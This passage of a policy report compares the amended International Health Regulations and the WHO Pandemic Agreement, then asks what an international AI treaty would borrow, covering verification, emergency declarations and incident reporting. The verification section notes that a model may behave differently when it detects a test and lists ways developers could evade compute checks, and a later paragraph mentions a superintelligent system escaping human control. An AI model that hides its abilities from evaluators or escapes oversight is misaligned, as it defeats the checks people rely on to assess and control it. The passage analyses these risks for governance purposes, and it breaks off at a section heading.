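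Switzerland cited freedom of expression in its reservation about managing misinformation, which the amendments list among the capacities a country needs for communicating about risks. The Holy See, which is not a WHO member, reserved the right to decide case by case whether to follow the new financial mechanism, and declined to have the Assembly handle its disputes with WHO.

Most of the rejections express no opposition to the amendments. The Philippines welcomed the amendments in its rejection letter, and Germany wrote that it greatly regretted having to reject them. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*, Germany's constitution requires legislation before the amendments can bind the country, and the bill also needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. WHO's rules can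 treat a country's silence as consent, but its government must still follow its own constitution. For these countries, the opt-out process worked much like that of an ordinary treaty, and they rejected the amendments to gain time.

The shorter deadlines made this more common. Under the old periods, states would have had until March 2026 to object, and some of the seven might have finished their procedures by then, but the amendments would have taken effect a year later for everyone else. The earlier start came with several formal rejections, which look more serious than they are. Five European Union members rejected the amendments even though the EU Council had invited all members to accept them.

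The American rejection is different because the United States had started the amendment process and, in May 2024, was one of six countries that proposed the draft resolution to adopt the amendments, the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). After a change of president, it rejected the amendments in July 2025 without giving a reason in its letter. Under an opt-out rule, a new government that takes office before the deadline has the same chance to refuse as the old one had.

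The number of states under the amended rules has since grown slightly. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* lists the amendments as in force for 184 of 197 parties, with the other 13 under two older versions. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, several large countries among those 13 will not have accepted that category of emergency, though they would still have their duties under the ordinary international emergency. It is also unclear whether they may sit on the new committee, which the amendments open to all states parties.

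### Why the amendments came first

The amendments revised regulations that were already in force. If governments couldn't agree on a change to an article, they could keep the old article and still adopt the other changes. They did this with most of the 300 proposals. The treaty negotiators had no earlier treaty to keep in place where they disagreed. Without a clause on pathogens, the bargain would be incomplete, so countries that cared about that clause had reason to hold up everything else.

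The amendments also had a narrower agenda than the treaty. Most of them adjust procedures that health officials have used since 2005, and on the disputed points about money and products, governments accepted wording that required little of them. They could do so partly because they could continue the argument in the treaty talks, which still covered the exchange of pathogens, the transfer of technology and the duties to prevent animal diseases from spreading to people.

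The two negotiations divided the work, and the IHR group got the easier issues. Without the treaty talks, developing countries would probably have pressed their demands on pathogens and technology in the IHR talks, and the amendments might have stalled too. It would therefore be misleading to judge the two outcomes separately.

The amendments became binding quickly after June 2024 because they needed no international ratification stage, but this does not explain why governments agreed on them in the first place. The lack of that stage may even have made agreement harder, since a delegate who knows that silence will bind the government has more reason to examine every word. Slovakia showed this concern in a 2023 letter, refusing the shorter deadlines because it feared what the later amendments might contain.

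The amendments were adopted about a year before the Pandemic Agreement, but the gap in legal effect is much larger because the Agreement still binds nobody. Amending was the faster way to make binding law, but most of the resulting changes were modest.

Revising the IHR has not always been fast, either. WHO's members called for a revision in 1995, when the regulations covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Phelan and Gostin recount that it came ten years later, after SARS had shown how inadequate those rules were. The opt-out rule was available throughout that decade, but it saves time only after governments have agreed, by bringing the changes into legal effect sooner.

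### What AI would need

To take the same route, governments would need a binding text on AI to amend and an organisation whose members had already agreed that new rules would bind them unless they objected. WHO had a binding health text and this agreement from its members long before COVID-19, and the text has roots in nineteenth-century sanitary conventions.

No existing AI instrument offers this combination. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join it, but an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one government can block a change all the others want. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security, which would leave out much of what worries people about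 frontier AI.

The European Union's AI Act has a faster procedure. The European Commission can update some technical parts of the Act, including the amount of computing power above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An update takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. This resembles the opt-out rule, except that an objection stops the change for everyone instead of exempting one country. The Act is also EU law, so the United States and China have no vote on it.

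The United Nations' Global Digital Compact and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, have wider support. Neither is binding, so amending them would not create legal duties. Some UN agencies have procedures similar to WHO's. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, can adopt standards that take effect unless most of its members disapprove. It could set such standards for AI in aircraft, but its mandate covers only aviation.

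The IHR would apply to one kind of AI disaster. They cover outbreaks of any origin, so a government would have to report an outbreak of a disease that someone had designed with the help of an AI model. That duty would begin only with the outbreak and would not cover the model or the company that built it. Phelan and Gostin argue that the 2024 amendments confirm a broad reading of WHO's power to make regulations, since they extend to finance and access to products. Even on that reading, the power concerns the international spread of disease, and using it to regulate AI systems in general would be hard to justify.

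A first AI treaty could still allow faster changes later if its drafters put technical rules, such as the definition of a dangerous capability or the deadline for reporting an incident, in an annex that members amend under an opt-out rule. States would first have to ratify the treaty itself. Some would also need parliamentary approval for later amendments, as Germany and Brazil did, unless their parliaments had agreed in advance to let the government accept technical changes.

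## What can the accords make a government do?

Both accords create legal duties, but neither lets anyone force a government to act. A few duties are precise enough for other governments to see when a state has broken them, and these are mostly about giving WHO information. Where a duty would cost money or involve sharing vaccines or pressuring companies, negotiators nearly always added words that let each government decide how much to do.

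### How firmly the two texts bind

In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation, but qualifying words can remove most of a duty. A government that "shall, as appropriate" do something decides for itself what is appropriate. One that must act "subject to available resources" can answer a complaint by saying that its budget is too small.

The table sorts some of the main duties by how much choice they leave governments. The IHR examples come from WHO's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), which contains the amended regulations, and the others come from WHO's published text of the Agreement.

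| Force | Amended IHR | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Notify WHO of a possible international emergency "within 24 hours of assessment"; explain disruptive border measures "within 48 hours of implementation" | "Each Party shall monitor its preparedness capacities"; "Each Party shall report periodically" on how it applies the treaty |
| Qualified | Maintain or increase health funding "subject to applicable law and available resources"; help other states "to the extent possible" | Promote technology transfer "as appropriate"; take the One Health measures "that it considers appropriate" |
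| Encouragement | A state "should nevertheless keep WHO advised" of events that fall short of notification; it "should provide, to the extent possible, support" for WHO's response | A party "should avoid maintaining national stockpiles" larger than it needs; it "is urged to establish" a body to coordinate its ministries |

The strictest duties in either text are those the IHR requires governments to meet within hours, because a missed deadline is a visible breach. But the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts only once the government has assessed the outbreak, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. The 24-hour deadline for answering WHO's questions is harder to delay, because WHO knows when it asked, and the government must also provide whatever information is available within that time.

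The Agreement's firm duties mostly concern domestic matters, such as monitoring a government's own preparedness and strengthening the authority that approves its medicines. Several others only require a government to follow a procedure. During a pandemic, for example, each party "shall consider setting aside" some of its purchased vaccines, drugs and tests for countries that are struggling to get them, so a government that considers this and then keeps every dose has complied. Parties must also have policies on the conditions they attach to publicly funded research, but each can adapt those policies to its domestic circumstances.

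The Agreement's most demanding commitment, the 20% target for vaccines, drugs and tests, will fall on companies through their contracts with WHO. WHO may be able to enforce those contracts, depending on terms that governments still have to settle, but it will have no similar way to enforce a treaty duty against a state.

Under Article 22, the Agreement gives WHO's secretariat, including the Director-General, no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's law or policy. It also gives the secretariat no power to require "specific actions", such as lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. The IHR have no equivalent clause, but the result is much the same because WHO's recommendations under them are only advice.

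The limit in Article 22 applies to the secretariat, not to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states that join the treaty. But the conference has little power to impose anything. Its guidelines on prevention will be non-binding, and amendments to the treaty will bind only the parties that accept them. The one exception is for later annexes on procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters, where the conference can choose a rule that binds every party that doesn't opt out within six months. A government that has joined the Agreement could therefore acquire new duties by staying silent, though probably not very controversial ones.

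### What follows a breach

If a party to the Agreement never writes the prevention plan it promised, the failure would come to light, if at all, mainly through the party's own periodic report. The conference will decide what these reports must contain and how often they are due. WHO's secretariat will publish them online, leaving out whatever national confidentiality laws protect.

Every five years, the conference will also review how the treaty is working. At its second meeting, it is supposed to approve a mechanism for considering the reports and recommending improvements. Under Article 19, this mechanism must be "non-adversarial, non-punitive" and its recommendations will not bind anyone. The parties have to adopt the mechanism's rules by consensus, so a government that fears scrutiny can delay them.

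Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* that negotiators replaced the word "compliance" with "monitoring implementation". They add that this changes less than it seems to, because a state either meets a legal duty or does not, whatever the treaty calls it. The change does affect who may declare a party in breach, since no body under the Agreement has that job.

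The IHR give an injured state slightly more recourse. If a government closes its border in a way that significantly disrupts travel or trade, it must give WHO its scientific reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. A country harmed by the closure can ask for talks, which stay confidential unless the states involved agree otherwise. The new committee of states parties is meant to help governments learn from one another and cannot rule on complaints. In 2027, the World Health Assembly will review how the amended regulations are working.

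Disputes can go to arbitration only if the governments involved consent. Under the IHR, a state can declare in advance that it accepts binding arbitration, but the declaration applies only to disputes with states that have made the same one. Otherwise the governments negotiate or agree to ask the Director-General for help. The Agreement requires both sides to consent to arbitration in writing. A government that would probably lose can therefore decline. Neither text gives patients, companies or campaigners a way to bring a case.

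Neither accord provides for fines, trade sanctions or expulsion, and neither creates inspectors with a right to enter a country. The IHR define "verification" as a state's own confirmation to WHO of what is happening on its territory. If a state refuses WHO's help in assessing an outbreak on the spot, WHO may tell other states what it knows, which is the closest thing to a penalty for refusing. Publicity is WHO's main form of pressure, and it can be considerable, since a country may lose trade and visitors when an emergency is declared. However, that pressure falls on countries with outbreaks, including those that reported them promptly.

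### How governments have kept the IHR

The 2005 version of the IHR has applied since June 2007, so there is a long record of how governments treat binding health rules that carry no penalties. Under the regulations, a government must report an outbreak early and, in return, other governments must avoid needless restrictions on its travel and trade, but governments have broken both commitments.

The best-known and most consequential case of late reporting came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes delays in reporting the first cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. China also seemed slow to respond to WHO's formal request for verification. Together, the delays created the impression that the Chinese authorities were playing down the outbreak. A single case cannot show how often governments report late, and a reliable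 rate would be hard to calculate because outsiders seldom know when officials first understood what was happening.

Travel restrictions are easier to count because governments have to announce them. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, looked for the travel rules of all 196 states bound by the IHR. They searched government websites first, then travel and news sites, and wrote to embassies when the information was missing or contradictory. Of the 187 states with usable data, 43 (23%) banned foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola transmission, and another 15 (8%) imposed other substantial restrictions, such as demanding a medical certificate. The remaining states, more than two-thirds of the total, imposed no substantial restrictions. The search took place in 2015 and relied heavily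 on online sources, so it may have missed measures that governments had already lifted or never published.

During COVID-19, many governments restricted travel against WHO's advice. When WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, its Emergency Committee advised against any travel or trade restriction on the information then available. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* reports that some countries had already imposed restrictions and many more did so immediately afterwards. *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites a count by the International Organisation for Migration of 174 countries, territories and areas with restrictions by 23 March. Another count, in *Policy challenges*, gives 96 countries with some kind of border measure by 3 April. The later count is lower, so the two must have used different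 definitions or sources, but both show that restrictions were very widespread.

These figures do not measure how many governments broke the law. Article 43 lets a state go further than WHO advises, but the state breaches the IHR if it cannot justify the measure or does not explain it to WHO. Lawyers disagree about how many governments did so. Some argue that indiscriminate border closures violated the regulations, while others consider them a necessary part of infection control. The evidence was changing every week in early 2020, so it was difficult to say that any particular measure had no scientific basis. The rule is flexible enough that governments can try to defend almost any measure they take in a crisis.

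The IHR required countries to have the staff, laboratories and procedures to detect and report outbreaks by 2012. *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* names weak implementation of the IHR as a cause of the epidemic that began in the region in 2013. That is a judgment about one epidemic, and poverty could explain both the weak implementation and the spread of the disease. Either way, the legal deadline did not get the required capacities built.

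WHO learns about these capacities mainly from an annual questionnaire in which each government scores itself. Deol and colleagues write that researchers routinely question the reliability of the scores because governments can manipulate them. WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess a country, to address this weakness, but it is voluntary and its use remains limited. A newer system of review by other governments is also voluntary. Countries that invite outside experts may have less to hide, so comparing their own scores with the experts' scores is not a reliable guide to how accurate self-scoring is worldwide.

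### Do treaties work without penalties?

In a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to answer this question for treaties in general. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only about 82 of those reported enough detail for their results to be pooled, Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

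The pooled studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labor, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which shows how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with the studies linking it to worse human rights practices and more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

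Outside trade and finance, the team compared four treaty features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The team defines enforcement as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other authority can impose, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. On that view, the pandemic accords have the wrong design, because they rely on reports and oversight and rule out punishment.

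The review gives reason for caution about the accords but does not prove that they will fail. A Z-statistic depends on a study's precision as well as the size of the effect, so pooling Z-statistics does not measure how much good a treaty did. Dividing eighty-two studies among six policy areas and four design features also leaves little evidence on each. An average can hide individual successes, and the lack of a significant effect does not show that a treaty had no effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because few rigorous studies exist.

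A more serious difficulty is that governments choose which treaties to join and what to put in them. They probably accept penalties most readily when they already mean to comply. If so, penalties are partly a sign of commitment, and adding them to a treaty that governments do not want to comply with might achieve little or stop them from joining. Studies that compare members with non-members can also miss a treaty's influence if non-members change their behavior too.

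It is also not entirely clear what counts as enforcement. The team's earlier protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" among the enforcement mechanisms to be examined, but the published finding concerns formal sanctions. The protocol also included a plan to examine health separately, but health is not one of the six policy areas in the results. Applying the finding to the accords therefore means assuming that health treaties work more like environmental or human rights treaties than like trade treaties.

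*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that countries exchange benefits under trade agreements. If one breaks its promises, it injures an identifiable partner, which then has a reason to bring a claim. Neglecting disease surveillance slightly harms every country, but no particular one until an outbreak spreads, so hardly any government would start a dispute over another's laboratories.

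### The case for soft duties

Many specialists in health law think this debate focuses too much on punishment. During the negotiations, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues (2023) argued in *International pandemic governance need not prioritize compliance and sanctions* that efforts to secure compliance should be part of broader support for implementing the treaty fairly. A country that lacks epidemiologists needs money and training, and a fine would reduce both.

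*Increasing compliance with international pandemic law* (Kavanagh, Wenham and colleagues, 2023) examines why states obey international law even without sanctions. It sorts the methods of encouraging compliance into three models. In a "police patrol", an institution routinely looks for violations. A "fire alarm" lets those who notice a violation report it, and a "community organiser" helps people within a country put pressure on their own government. Much of the effect of these methods depends on reputation and habit. Officials who must report every year may set up offices to do it, and the staff of those offices then have an interest in the treaty's success. Poirier and Hoffman's results offer some support for this view, because they found larger effects around the time of signing than after a treaty had entered into force. They think the attention and contact involved in negotiating may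 themselves change what governments do.

The IHR record supports part of this argument. The regulations have created routines, including annual reports and offices that WHO can reach at any hour. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, most states imposed no substantial travel restrictions, even though nothing compelled them to hold back. It isn't clear how much credit the IHR deserve for that, since a country with few travelers from the region had little to gain from a ban. In 2020, fear was widespread and most governments were restricting travel, so hardly any were left to exert peer pressure against restrictions.

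Funding has been the weakest part of the accords. The IHR set a deadline for building capacities without a fund to pay for them, and the 2024 amendments still rely on voluntary contributions. The self-assessments also show that governments can report on time every year without giving an accurate picture. The soft duties seem to have worked when compliance was easy or when a government already wanted to do what they required. They did much less when a government expected an immediate loss from complying.

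Defenders can reply that the IHR are a poor test of soft duties because they use few of the available methods. Kavanagh and colleagues found that existing and proposed health law included only a few of the mechanisms that have worked in other fields. Deol and colleagues want independent monitoring alongside self-reporting, citing climate and labor institutions as examples. Health Policy Watch's *Researchers propose soft incentives to encourage countries to implement pandemic agreement* describes a similar proposal from 2023 to build accountability into the Agreement from the start. Governments took little of this advice. The Agreement leaves the details to a conference that does not yet exist, so no one can test for years whether better-designed soft duties would have done more.

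Lazarus (2024) asks whether decision-makers should approve a pandemic treaty that lacks enforcement. Rejecting it would make sense if a stronger treaty were available, but the NUS Centre for International Law's *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024) suggests that none was. It concludes from the IHR talks that states can agree on matters that are not too contentious if they do not have to submit to strict accountability. The realistic alternative to a weak text was probably no new text, and a weak text at least preserves a forum in which governments can strengthen its terms.

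### What an AI treaty would have to verify

The IHR can function without inspectors because outbreaks are hard to hide for long. Patients go to hospitals, and travelers carry the disease to other countries, whose governments must, as far as practicable, report imported cases to WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also act on unofficial reports. By contrast, the evidence that a developer has trained a dangerous AI model consists of computing records, test results and the model's files, all on machines the developer controls. Other countries might not learn about the model until someone used it.

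How much this matters depends on what the treaty requires. If it only required governments to report serious AI incidents, it could use the IHR's deadlines and tolerate some late reports. Many incidents would have victims or witnesses outside the company. Trust would be a much weaker basis for a treaty that limited how powerful a model anyone may build. A state that kept to the limit while a rival secretly exceeded it could lose a commercial or military advantage, so it would want proof that its rivals were complying before it limited itself. *Strategies for achieving global collective action* notes that disarmament treaties depend on independent inspection because every state has an interest in whether the others comply. A limit on AI would need inspection for the same reason.

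*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strict oversight of any model developed with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Article 22 of the Pandemic Agreement denies WHO this kind of power over its members. A summary of the proposal, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, says the rules should ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and calls the computing threshold an "initial filter" because it cannot identify every dangerous system.

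The table compares what inspectors would need to establish with the proposed checks and the ways a developer or government might evade them.

| What needs verifying | Possible check | What might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power a country has | Register advanced chips and inspect the data centers that hold them | Smuggled chips and undeclared sites |
| What the chips are doing | Examine records of large computing jobs, or monitor the chips directly | A training run split into smaller jobs or disguised as ordinary use |
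| What a finished model can do | Evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | Abilities that the testers miss or that developers add later |
| Whether the model is secure | Audit the developer's protection against theft | Copies that left before the audit |

Chips and data centers are the most promising place to start. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large data center is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling. Inspectors could plausibly confirm how many chips a declared site contains. They would then know how much computing a country could do, but not what it was using the chips for, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. To find out, inspectors would need information about what the chips are running, which companies regard as a trade secret and governments may regard as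 a military secret.

Checking the models is even harder. An evaluation can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it has none, and a model may behave differently when it can detect a test. Model files are also easy to copy, so once a model has been stolen or released, inspecting the data center where it was trained no longer controls who can run it. Inspectors might never learn about smaller models that fall below the computing threshold.

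David Manheim writes in *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* that experts consider verification and enforcement possible, and that the real obstacle is reaching agreement. He may be right about very large training runs at known sites, but it is much less certain that inspectors could rule out someone building a dangerous model by other means. A treaty with partial verification might still be useful if cheating were expensive, slow and likely to be detected, but members would have to decide how much cheating they could tolerate.

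*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different check: states would deploy AI agents built to refuse any instruction that would breach a particular treaty. If this worked, it could make some promises more credible than a government's word. But other states would still need to verify that the agents had that design and that the government was not running different ones elsewhere. The approach also controls what finished agents do, so it would be of little help if the treaty is meant to prevent someone from building a dangerous system.

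Nearly all of these checks depend on access. If inspectors needed an invitation, a government could keep them away from a data center that was breaking the treaty's limit on AI development. A treaty with such a limit would therefore need its members to agree in advance to inspections, including ones they would rather refuse. WHO's members have not agreed to inspections on those terms, even for outbreaks.

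## Which parts of the accords have been proposed for AI?

Proposals for AI mostly borrow the parts of WHO's law that don't require inspectors. Four elements recur in these proposals: a power to declare an emergency, a duty to notify other states, a framework convention with later protocols, and a standing agency. Only the emergency power and the duty to notify clearly come from the IHR. Framework conventions and standing agencies are common in international law, and people who propose them for AI have usually taken them from fields other than health.

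### How often WHO is the model

Only a minority of proposals for an international AI body use WHO as a model. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts the proposed bodies by seven functions, including building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, running joint research and responding to emergencies. WHO's best-known power falls under emergency response. The other functions have more famous precedents, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for scientific assessment, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for inspections, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for joint research.

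Proposed treaties have even less in common with health law. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which reviews proposals made since 2023, most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, with suggested limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some would let only a single international laboratory build models above a higher limit, and a few would ban the most powerful models outright. The IHR have no counterpart to these rules. One proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, follows the example of aviation and shipping. An international body would certify each country's regulation of AI, and members could refuse imports that depend on AI from countries that failed certification.

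People who use WHO as a precedent also use others. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) comes from a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The group looked for lessons in five fields: nuclear safety, climate, trade, public health, and aviation and shipping, and attached at least one precedent to each recommendation. Of the 23 recommendations on safety, inclusion and responsibilities, five cite WHO, five cite the IAEA and eleven cite the World Trade Organization.

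Many other references to health are less specific. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* lists infectious disease, alongside the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear proliferation, among the threats that rival states have tackled together. Robinson and Üzümcü use infectious disease in much the same way. Such passages support the claim that rivals can cooperate, but they contain no provisions that the drafters of an AI treaty could copy.

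Three works propose AI versions of specific IHR mechanisms. The World Internet Conference group adapts the Emergency Committee and the reporting system. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* (Truby) adapts the emergency declaration. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adapts the list of diseases that governments must always report.

All of these mechanisms date from the 2005 regulations, not from the 2024 amendments. The Pandemic Agreement has contributed even less. The World Internet Conference group's table of health instruments lists the IHR and the tobacco convention but not the Agreement, which the Assembly had adopted six months earlier. None of the three works proposes an AI version of the Agreement's most original part, the exchange of pathogens for a share of the vaccines. The group wants richer countries to share algorithms, computing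 power and data with poorer ones, but it cites trade rules as the precedent and doesn't make the sharing a reward for disclosing risks. People debating AI have mainly cited the Agreement as an example of how treaty talks can go, as Manheim's essay does.

### A power to declare an AI emergency

Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, wants governments to agree on what counts as an AI emergency before one happens. To qualify, an event would have to be extraordinary, threaten serious harm across borders and be more than any one country could handle. The development, use or malfunction of AI would also have to be a cause, or be credibly suspected as one. The first signs may look like an ordinary outage, with card payments failing or ambulances going to the wrong address, and investigators may not establish the cause until much later, if ever.

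Governments would also agree on triggers and a severity scale, and name a global coordinator who could convene them quickly. They would link their reporting systems so countries and companies could exchange essential information within minutes. They would prepare authenticated radio broadcasts and similar methods for reaching the public when networks are unreliable, and list containment measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Truby would place all this within the United Nations but sees no need for a new agency, because existing rules on health, nuclear accidents, telecommunications and cybercrime already contain the components.

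Truby's definition resembles the IHR's definition of a public health emergency of international concern, but could be harder to apply. The IHR require only that an event may need a coordinated international response. Under Truby's definition, somebody would have to judge that no country could cope alone, and a powerful government in the middle of a crisis might well deny that.

The World Internet Conference group goes much further, proposing that countries that identify a potentially catastrophic risk could quickly act together to suspend hazardous research, restrict flows of money and technology, or halt dangerous deployments. The group cites the IHR Emergency Committee as precedent, but neither the committee nor WHO's Director-General has such powers. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) adds that WHO's secretariat holds emergency authority only to the extent that states delegate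 it. The precedent therefore supports a fast procedure for raising an alarm, but the power to stop a company's research would have to come from national law or a new treaty.

An alarm without legal force can still be useful if each government has decided beforehand how to respond. Truby wants every country to name an AI emergency contact available at all hours, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and rehearse with other countries. This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, since a government can do most of it alone.

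Chatham House suggests that international organisations prepare protocols in advance and use them when a crisis affects their work, which would not require new treaties. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Both bodies could act during a crisis without fresh consent from every state, but only within their mandates, and neither has authority over the companies that build frontier models.

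According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby has since considered a harder case, in which a superintelligent system escapes human control. Governments might then have to negotiate with it, and they have not decided who could legitimately speak for humanity. The IHR offer no model for this, because responding to a virus does not involve negotiating with it.

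### A duty to notify other states

Under the IHR, governments must notify the WHO of potential emergencies, and they usually learn of outbreaks from hospitals and laboratories. With frontier AI, the developer will often be the first to see the danger. An AI version of the rule would therefore need to require companies to tell their government and governments to tell other states.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting has to be mandatory because of what they call "detection asymmetry". Developers can see most hazards before anyone else but have the least incentive to report them, while those who could judge the harm, such as health services or the police, cannot see the event that caused it.

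The World Internet Conference group would require companies and research institutions to carry out standard risk assessments and share information while they develop a model, allocate computing power and use data. This duty would start earlier than the one in the IHR, under which a government has to notify WHO only once an event occurs.

Some laws already require AI companies to report incidents, but mostly after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. All four categories of serious incident in the European Union's AI Act also require harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice may be stricter, since its rule on serious cybersecurity breaches could cover the theft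 of a model.

### A stolen model under the IHR's test

A model's weights are the numbers that its training produces. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a company discovers that intruders copied its best model's weights a week ago. Nobody knows who has the files, and they have caused no known harm so far.

The IHR would probably not apply to the theft, because they cover events that involve disease or could cause it. Their test is still worth trying, with "harm" in place of "disease". The test, a decision chart in Annex 2, starts with four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, and a government must report every case of these. For any other event, the government answers four questions and must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes.

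1. **Is the impact serious?** So far there is none. Annex 2 allows a yes when the risk is significant even though few people are ill, but health officials can usually judge a known pathogen from earlier outbreaks. For a stolen model, they would have to rely largely on the developer's own tests, which may understate what a thief could do with it.
2. **Is the event unusual or unexpected?** The first such theft would be. If thefts became common, the answer could change to no, although each theft would be just as dangerous.
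3. **Is there a significant risk of international spread?** Yes, since anyone can send a file abroad in minutes. But the same is true of almost any incident involving an online model, so the question does little to separate grave incidents from trivial ones.
4. **Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?** Probably not. The question reflects the IHR's aim of avoiding needless restrictions, and closing a border does not stop a file.

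Two answers are yes, which is enough to require notification, so a government that wanted to report the theft could justify doing so. A government that preferred not to report it could answer no to every question by arguing that hackers often break into technology companies and that nothing shows the files have left the country.

The health test is unreliable here because it depends on signs such as the patients an outbreak produces. A stolen model may leave no trace outside the developer's network until someone uses it.

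### The same theft under the AI criteria

Gomez and colleagues designed their test partly for cases like this. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should get information or help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. The table applies the criteria to the stolen weights.

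| Criterion | What the assessor decides | The stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Whether AI was a cause of the incident | Yes, if being the thing stolen counts |
| 2. Scope | Whether existing law excludes the field, as it often does for military uses | Not excluded, unless the model is a military one |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether the incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control | Yes, so the result is "escalate" |
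| 4. Pattern | Whether earlier incidents had the same root cause | Unknown |
| 5. Harm | Whether a recognised harm has occurred and reached one of the top two of five levels of severity | No |
| 6. Spread | Whether containing the incident requires countries to work together | Yes |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others | Not yet |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrowly avoided incident has exposed a weakness that others share | Possibly, if other developers have the same security flaw |

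The assessor can stop at the third criterion. Without it, the theft would lead to an alert at most, because the only other way to reach "escalate" requires severe harm. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that waiting is dangerous because the developer that discovers a theft is unlikely to see what the thief does next, so by the time anyone confirms harm, it may be too late to intervene. The full paper limits early escalation to incidents where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the risk and its results.

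Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the IHR's list of diseases that governments must always report, but their version requires reporting earlier. The IHR list covers cases of disease, so at least one person must already be infected. Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a smallpox sample from a laboratory, a theft the list doesn't cover. Earlier reporting makes sense for AI because copying a model is much easier than growing and spreading a virus.

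The first criterion could undo this repair. If intruders used ordinary hacking tools, the model was the target of the theft and not its cause, so an assessor who read the criterion literally would discard the incident before reaching the rule about stolen weights. The wording needs an explicit exception. In one of the trials, a similarly strict standard led to a "discard" result for an alleged ricin poisoning plot in India, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Under Truby's definition, credible suspicion would have met the condition on AI's role.

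Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten documented incidents and on altered versions of them. Under the criteria, five of the ten incidents called for escalation, two for alerts and three for no international response. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as a spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. None of the ten involved the theft of model weights, so the rule on weight theft remains untested.

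The criteria were harder to apply to continuing harms that have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. No single conversation would call for an international response, but people in many countries are always affected. Counting this as a trigger would make the alarm permanent and therefore useless, while excluding it would leave a serious harm unreported. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

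One useful part of the health test in Annex 2 is that officials consider whether an event is unusual for the place, season or population. A disease that is always present may therefore need no notification until cases exceed the normal level. Health agencies can make this comparison because they have years of comparable records. AI companies hold most of the equivalent data and define harms in different ways, so governments would have to agree on what to count before they could use a similar test for AI.

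### A framework convention with later protocols

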